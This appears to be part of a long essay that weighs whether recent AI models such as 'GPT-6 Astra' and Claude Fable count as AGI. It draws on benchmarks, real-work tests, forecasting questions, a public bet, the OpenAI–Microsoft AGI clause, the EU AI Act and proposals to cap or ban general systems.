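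For a definition that asks for "a system", OpenAI has the better argument. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and we don't call that outside help. The adapter stores Astra's own reasoning and, according to OpenAI, its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. We would judge differently if engineers had supplied a maze-solving program, because some of the skill would then be theirs. ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers. That case is harder to judge, because the human testers had no computer to write programs on.

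The 62.7% also reflects external memory, not just the model's weights, because the standard harness carries notes forward. Any test of a long task has to give the model some kind of memory, and the choice of memory can affect the score more than the choice of model. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, against a published 30.16% without it.

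Even a perfect score is limited evidence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's later version, reached 100% with the adapter in results released on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a program that anyone can download and run offline. Contest entries are built to win one contest, so a good result at the games doesn't by itself show that a system can do anything else. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does "not claim" that it is AGI, and notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and closed goals.

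What counts as the system matters in mathematics too. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had translated it into a formal language and checked it. AGI Society rightly concludes that abilities spread over several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra. If we instead treat OpenAI's whole collection of models as the system, we would need evidence that they work together on other jobs as well as they did on this proof.

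Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that bound to 186.

### The case that generality is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026, well before Astra, that language models already have general intelligence. In their view, generality requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or mastery of every field. We apply that standard to each other. A physicist who speaks one language and can't draw still has general intelligence, so failing at some tasks isn't enough to show that a model lacks it.

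Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still, arguing that AGI arrived with the first large language models, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of skill, so the early language models count as general although they were barely articulate, and a superhuman pocket calculator counts as narrow.

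Agüera y Arcas's reason is that predicting the next word is a broader task than it looks. To continue the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, so by noon it had", a model needs to know something about heat as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability, because people can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. He accepts that language is a separate faculty in the human brain, but he sees no such clean separation in language models. Models can also call other programs for tasks they do badly.

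This argument explains how one training task could produce breadth, and the Apple experiment in which Claude controlled a robot arm is a good example of language making an unexpected task possible. But the argument doesn't specify how well a system must perform the tasks it attempts. An early chatbot would attempt a tax return, for example, but couldn't complete it correctly. Morris and colleagues' table classifies such a system as "Emerging AGI", but most of the definitions compared earlier require more.

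Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, does set a standard: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of very different jobs before its release in November:

- It turned a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console on the first try, working from the code of two existing apps because there seemed to be no public instructions.
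- It designed a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, after screening 22 ideas and reading public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan from a team of MBA students, but stopped the trial before the model could run the business.
- It rebuilt a notoriously demanding 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but called the first version "accurate and joyless", and the model needed repeated feedback to fix faults it hadn't noticed.

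Mollick's conclusion is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". It rests on one user's trials, without repeated runs or blind grading, so it can't establish how often Fable would succeed. The trials do provide evidence of breadth that separate benchmarks don't, because the literature course needed scholarship, design, writing and programming in a single job. However, Fable used multiple agents rather than a single running instance, with some criticising every word and others checking facts against the sources.

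### The case that it is not

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use vast amounts of computation for even the simplest query. It would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less. This is one of the few objections to current models that relies on a limited budget. Being more compact than humans is too strict a threshold for AGI, because humans themselves would fail it. The objection is more convincing as a criticism of how models learn.

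ARC-AGI-3 gives evidence for and against Bach's point. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It therefore learned the games from less experience than people did. But the action count excludes what the model learned in training, which ran on more than 100,000 chips. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience. Astra does well on experience, which the games measure, but nobody has measured its priors.

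Astra's best run was also expensive. It cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers, which were about $12.78 per game attempted plus $5 for each one completed. At electricity prices, the energy a human brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, although it would be fairer to compare that with the electricity Astra used than with the price OpenAI charges.

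After using Astra, Ben Goertzel said that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The first claim may be true of his own work but doesn't hold for everyone, since no mathematician had produced the bound of 186. The prime number result is evidence of one kind of creativity, solving a known problem in a new way, but not of the kind needed to decide which problem is worth solving.

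Musser adds that current models don't keep learning after training. Brockman regards that as an implementation detail. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, whether or not the memory is in the weights. He was surprised by how far models had got by writing things down in a "scratchpad". Astra can now keep notes across long programming sessions and search earlier parts of the record. This lets it learn on the job, but only what can be written down. A year of violin practice, for example, teaches a person skills that notes can't capture. *A Definition of AGI* gave the GPT-5 of 2025 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

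*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, is mainly concerned with reliability. It argues that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Marcus said that Huang's announcement contained "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses such critics of changing their standards, because Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but now emphasises a bet on ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. Both complaints have some force, because a claim of AGI can't be settled if critics change the test after each success or if the company making the claim names no test.

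### What happened on real work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to test flexibility in the real world by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, and Epoch AI judged them by the standard it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

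Two stronger models arrived in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two differed much more on Epoch AI's own work, where Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no higher than its predecessor's average in October. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

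A model can average 82% without passing once. Suppose an acceptable report has to meet twenty requirements, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the rest. It will meet all twenty only about 2% of the time. An employer who has to find and repair the faults may save much less than 82% of the work.

Some of the failures also involved creativity. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch AI's employees are specialists in this work, so its standard is much higher than the "unskilled person" of Morris and colleagues' lowest level. A model could fail to meet that standard and still do better than most adults.

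GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, samples a wider range of work than one organisation's, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering, and describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to track the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, and because Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A model may therefore be able to do a task but be too expensive to use for it.

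### The four requirements in turn

These tests provide far more evidence about breadth than about the other requirements. OpenAI doesn't disclose Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether one set of weights produced all its scores. Brockman told Stratechery that the company wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack", but that goal doesn't show how Astra is built. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so the results in its list may come from different configurations.

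For the same reason, we can learn little from the scores about a shared budget. Every test starts with a fresh allowance of computation, so using a lot of it on a mathematics problem leaves Astra with no less for an office workflow. If Astra is one network, its weights would be a shared budget, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many networks it has or how much capacity each task takes from the others.

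The closest thing to a shared body is a single computer. In an OpenAI video that Axios describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI chose this demonstration, and none of the jobs had to wait for another, whereas jobs that all needed a robot's only arm would have to take turns.

| Requirement | What the evidence shows | What would settle more |
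|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Strong for work on a computer: high scores in mathematics, science, programming, law and games, with marked weaknesses and no passes at Epoch AI's employee standard. Much weaker for physical work | Human scores on the same tests, and samples of ordinary jobs from more employers |
| Unity | One named model handles very different tasks, and memory within a task improves its results greatly. Its internal design is secret | One instance that has to use on Tuesday, in a different kind of job, what it learned on Monday |
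| Shared budget | Hardly tested. Each benchmark allows separate spending, and costs range from trivial to tens of thousands of dollars | One fixed allowance of money, time or computation for a mixed set of tasks |
| Common body | Several jobs at once on one computer, in a developer's video. Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm well but slowly | One robot or one computer with more urgent jobs than it can finish |

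## How far do forecasts, bets, contracts and laws depend on it?

There is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra has breadth, but little evidence that it meets the other three requirements. We can leave the matter there in conversation, but forecasters, gamblers, company lawyers and legislators need a rule that decides when a system qualifies. Some of their rules require a single system or set a cost limit, while others do neither.

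### Two questions on Metaculus

The most quoted forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, a website where well over a thousand volunteers have estimated when AI will pass each of two lists of tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) contains the easier list, and a question about a fully "general" system contains the harder one.

| | "Weakly general" system | "General" system |
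|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | A human-level score at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school-leaving test | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
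| Action | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, with robot hands |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both questions require a "single unified software system", and Matuschak's notes on AI timelines show that the two clauses are nearly identical. The stated purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tests. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or to name the parts it is handling while it builds the model car.

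System A, with its simple router, clearly fails this clause. The improved System A is harder to judge. Its planner could report on the model car while another specialist moved the hands, so it has the integration the clause requires, but it is still a set of specialised sub-systems. The answer might depend on which kind of ruling came first, because Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the criteria for the harder question, lists three ways to settle such a case: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

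The clause also demands less breadth than it seems to, because it allows a developer to train one network on exactly the four tests in the list. Matuschak was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass three of the four easier tests, and nobody would call that model general because of the fine-tuning. Training narrowly for the harder list would be more difficult, since a judge with two hours can ask about anything.

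The gap of three years and two months between the two medians doesn't measure the effect of requiring a single system, because both questions include that clause. It doesn't isolate the effect of any other requirement either, because almost everything else differs, including the length of the conversation, the subjects, the programming and the robot. The easier tests are also meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the harder ones need only be possible for some people. In October 2025 the gap was five years and eight months, and it then shrank by two and a half years although nobody had changed the clause.

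Suppose a forecaster expects separate machines to pass the four harder tests at the start of 2027, 2027, 2028 and 2030, with the robot test last, and expects that joining the skills in one system would take another six months. The forecast is then the middle of 2030. Removing the unity clause would bring it forward by six months, and removing the robot test would bring it forward by two years. If the forecaster instead expects one general model to acquire all four skills as it improves, the clause makes no difference. We could measure the clause's effect only by asking the same people a third question, identical except that separate systems would count.

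Who makes a forecast can matter more than any clause in its criteria. A small group of traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, at one point put the expected date for the harder question in 2036, under the same criteria. Part of the difference arises because an expected date is an average, and a few very late guesses pull it well past the median.

### A bet with a spending limit

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took a different approach to the same problem. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent sceptic about current AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

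- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
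- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries;
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks, so he can win only if it manages at least one of those that call for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A system could do everything else on the list, which is more than most people can do, and he would still lose. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so on paper he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity.

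The bet excludes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. It is also less strict than Metaculus about requiring a single system. Ten "completely separate systems" wouldn't count, but the bet allows some tailoring to each task, on the grounds that people also study films before they write good screenplays. The judges, whom both sides must accept, may decide for themselves how general the winning system or systems are.

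This rule can favour shared knowledge, without mentioning weights or architecture, because it limits what can be spent on each task. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. If building a legal specialist from nothing cost $30 million and adapting an existing general model cost $300,000, only the adapted model would fit within the limit. Most of its skill would therefore have to come from something its makers had already built, and the same is true of the film critic and the programmer.

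Each task has its own allowance of $1 million, so the tasks don't quite share a budget, and the cost of the original general model doesn't count. Under a shared limit of $10 million for all ten tasks, a developer could spend $5 million on screenplays and $100,000 on each of the others, for a total of $5.9 million. The separate limits are stricter because they rule out spending that much on a single task, but under them a developer never has to choose between tasks. They also lose their effect as computation gets cheaper. Once a legal specialist costs less than $1 million to build from nothing, only the wording about separate systems excludes it.

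The bet has about a year left to run. Marcus made a related forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged it correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by then, but no set of four. The forecast set a stricter test than the bet, because it required one system to do all the tasks it counted.

Some of the bet's tasks look much closer now. In 2026 Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the human baseline, and it translated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. The bet requires more than one such translation, and a proposed clarification would require correct translations of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that gets each paper right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.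 The judges might also have to decide whether the Navier–Stokes proof was a "paradigm-shifting" discovery. If they said yes, the credit would go to a different model from the one that translated the proof, and they would have to rule on whether two models from one laboratory count as separate systems.

### Surveys that don't ask for one system

Surveys of experts usually ask what work AI will be able to do, not how the system doing it will be built. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate every system discussed in the last section, but the survey also tested how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

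One version of the question was when "unaided machines" would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when machines could be built to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Neither required one machine to do more than one job. The combined forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

The 69-year gap is very odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every one of a surgeon's tasks, including coordinating the others, it's hard to see what remains of the job. The group's 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of at least sixty years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption",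 so deployment can explain the gap only if many of the researchers ignored that instruction.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficulties that people asked about "every task" might not have thought of. Another change in format also shifted the answers. When asked about tasks, researchers who estimated the probability by given years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who estimated the year for given probabilities put it 17 years away. Since the format of a question can change answers this much, a difference of a few years between two forecasts is poor evidence that the forecasters weighed the definitions.

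The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, that defines AGI more exactly. The system must be commercially available and must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, so if a lawyer's work on a contract costs $400, running the system to do the same work can cost up to $2,000.

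The cost limit in the panel's definition, like the one in the bet, applies to each piece of work separately. But it covers only the cost of using the system, not the cost of preparing it. A specialist that cost $30 million to build and $5 to run would satisfy the panel's definition but break the bet's rule. A general model that needed no preparation but cost $3,000 per contract would fail the panel's definition and comply with the bet.

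The panel was asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, assuming that they do so before 2100. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) answered 2047. These dates are often quoted as plain predictions, but they depend on that assumption, which the median expert gave an 80% chance of being true. If we treat the median answers as one person's view, a 50% chance overall corresponds to a 62.5% chance under the assumption (50 ÷ 80). The experts' figures under the assumption were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median would be around 2057.

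Here are the rules together:

| Rule | Work required | One system? | Limit on cost | Physical work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Yes | None | No | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general | Four harder tests | Yes | None | Yes | Median November 2030 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight tasks out of ten | Not ten separate ones | About $1 million and ten person-weeks to prepare for each task | No | Deadline December 2027 |
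| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task | No | Cheaper than people | Yes | Even chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation | No | Cheaper than people | Yes | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | "A system" | Five times the cost of people | No | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The harder Metaculus question requires both a single system and a body, yet its date is nearly twenty years earlier than that of the 2026 panel, whose definition requires no robot. If those two requirements were what made AGI distant, the question should have one of the latest dates in the table. The obvious explanation for the gap is breadth, since the question's four tests are far fewer than the tasks of every office profession. But the two groups also consist of different people, so we can't tell from the table how much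 of the gap comes from the definitions.

### The contract that ended at AGI

For several years, a great deal of money seemed to depend on the meaning of "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that followed.

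The only public definition of AGI at the time was in OpenAI's Charter, which used the plural "systems" and left unclear whether AGI had to be a single system. A dispute over that question could have been worth billions. If OpenAI had built a hundred specialist systems that together outperformed people at most valuable work, it could have argued that AGI had arrived and Microsoft's rights had ended. Microsoft could have answered that no single system came close to outperforming people at most of that work.

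The companies avoided this argument by changing the test. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to earnings instead of intelligence, requiring systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers could still have disputed whether a system was able to earn that much. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

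Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed this issue from their contract. According to Microsoft (2026), it now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

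When OpenAI's president said in September that he believed the company had reached AGI, his remark did not affect what the two companies owed each other. Six months earlier, a formal declaration to the same effect would have gone to the panel, whose members might have had to decide whether OpenAI's many models counted as one system. Dates and a cap on payments serve the same commercial purpose and can be applied without a theory of intelligence.

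### A law about models

Legislators sometimes have to define generality rather than set a date. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that supply a "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many products. Suppliers have to document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. They have further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

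Breadth is therefore part of the legal definition, but the Act doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a simpler indicator. A model probably meets the definition if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every word fragment the model processes, so a network with a billion weights reaches this threshold after about 17 trillion fragments.

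The guidelines exclude, for example, models that only transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather, even when training them took more computation than the threshold. The transcription model generates text, so it meets both halves of the indicator, but the Commission still excludes it because its abilities are narrow. The definition can also cover a model below the threshold that turns out to be unusually general. The law therefore uses computation only as a convenient sign of breadth, not as a budget that a system has to keep within to count as general.

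The definition applies to individual models, so Systems A and B could carry different duties despite identical scores, solely because their makers divided the weights differently. Suppose training each of System A's ten specialists took 2 × 10²² operations. The total is 2 × 10²³, twice the threshold, but each specialist falls below it and has only one skill, so System A probably contains no general-purpose model. System B, trained with the same total, passes the threshold in a single network and can write French. To avoid those duties, its supplier would have to argue that ten tasks aren't a wide range.

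Developers have limited room to avoid the law by splitting a large model into small ones. The improved System A needs a planner that can interpret unfamiliar requests well enough to divide them, and today that planner would itself almost certainly be a general-purpose language model. The Act also regulates many uses regardless of design. Software that reads X-rays for doctors, for example, generally has to meet the rules for high-risk systems whether or not it shares its weights with a chess program.

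There is still a reasonable case for attaching duties to the model, because a flaw in one set of weights can appear in every product built on it. In the experiment with insecure code, for example, training on that code changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Ten separate specialist models don't share flaws in this way. But if the concern is what a product can do rather than how its faults spread, a law that applies to individual models will miss a capable product built from several narrow ones.

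### Could we keep the experts and forbid the generalist?

Some proposals would ban the most powerful general systems, not just regulate them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and co-founded Metaculus, made the best-known case for this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties could continue under lighter rules, so self-driving cars and a superhuman but narrow tool for protein research would remain legal.

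The essay also proposes hard caps of about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The cap on running is closer to a shared budget than anything in the forecasts or the bet, because everything the system does at a given moment has to fit within it. Aguirre would use scarcity to keep intelligence from growing too far, whereas Pei Wang regards it as the condition that makes intelligence necessary.

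The record of the past two years suggests that in many subjects we can't have expertise without breadth, although the plan to ban strong general models assumes we can. General models overtook specialised ones in olympiad mathematics within a year, and NVIDIA trained its small programming specialist on solutions written by a general model. A ban might therefore also remove a source of training data for the next specialists. Some expertise is also broad by nature. A good doctor has to understand a patient's account of their life, and a translator of legal contracts has to know a lot about business.

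Supporters have a good reply to at least part of this. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can transform a field when it has the right data, and weather forecasting and chip design may offer similar opportunities. A specialist that needs wide knowledge can still be limited to one task. Drexler's translation service, for example, could know history and chemistry but only translate. Aguirre's proposal also targets the combination of three properties, so it could allow a knowledgeable model that acts only under close human direction. Finally, supporters can accept that specialists would be somewhat worse without general models to learn from, and argue that the added safety is worth the loss, which is a judgement about risk that comparing models' performance can't settle.

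I would put more weight on a different difficulty, which is that permitted specialists can be combined.

A company could license a hundred narrow systems, add a planner and a shared memory, and obtain most of what the ban was meant to prevent, even though each narrow system would pass inspection on its own. Regulators could respond by judging whole products instead of single models, but they would then need a test of when connected parts form one system. An open market of agents would also have no owner to inspect. The limit on computation could be evaded the same way unless the rules specify which networks count together.

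Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a different kind of limit. They want laboratories to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. This would cap the level of ability without limiting its range. It would avoid the problem of separating experts from generalists, but it would need a single scale of "smart", which is hard to define when a system's abilities are uneven. A cap on the average score would treat an uneven system the same as an even one with the same average. A cap on the highest score would stop only the uneven system, which might be a protein specialist that Aguirre would allow.
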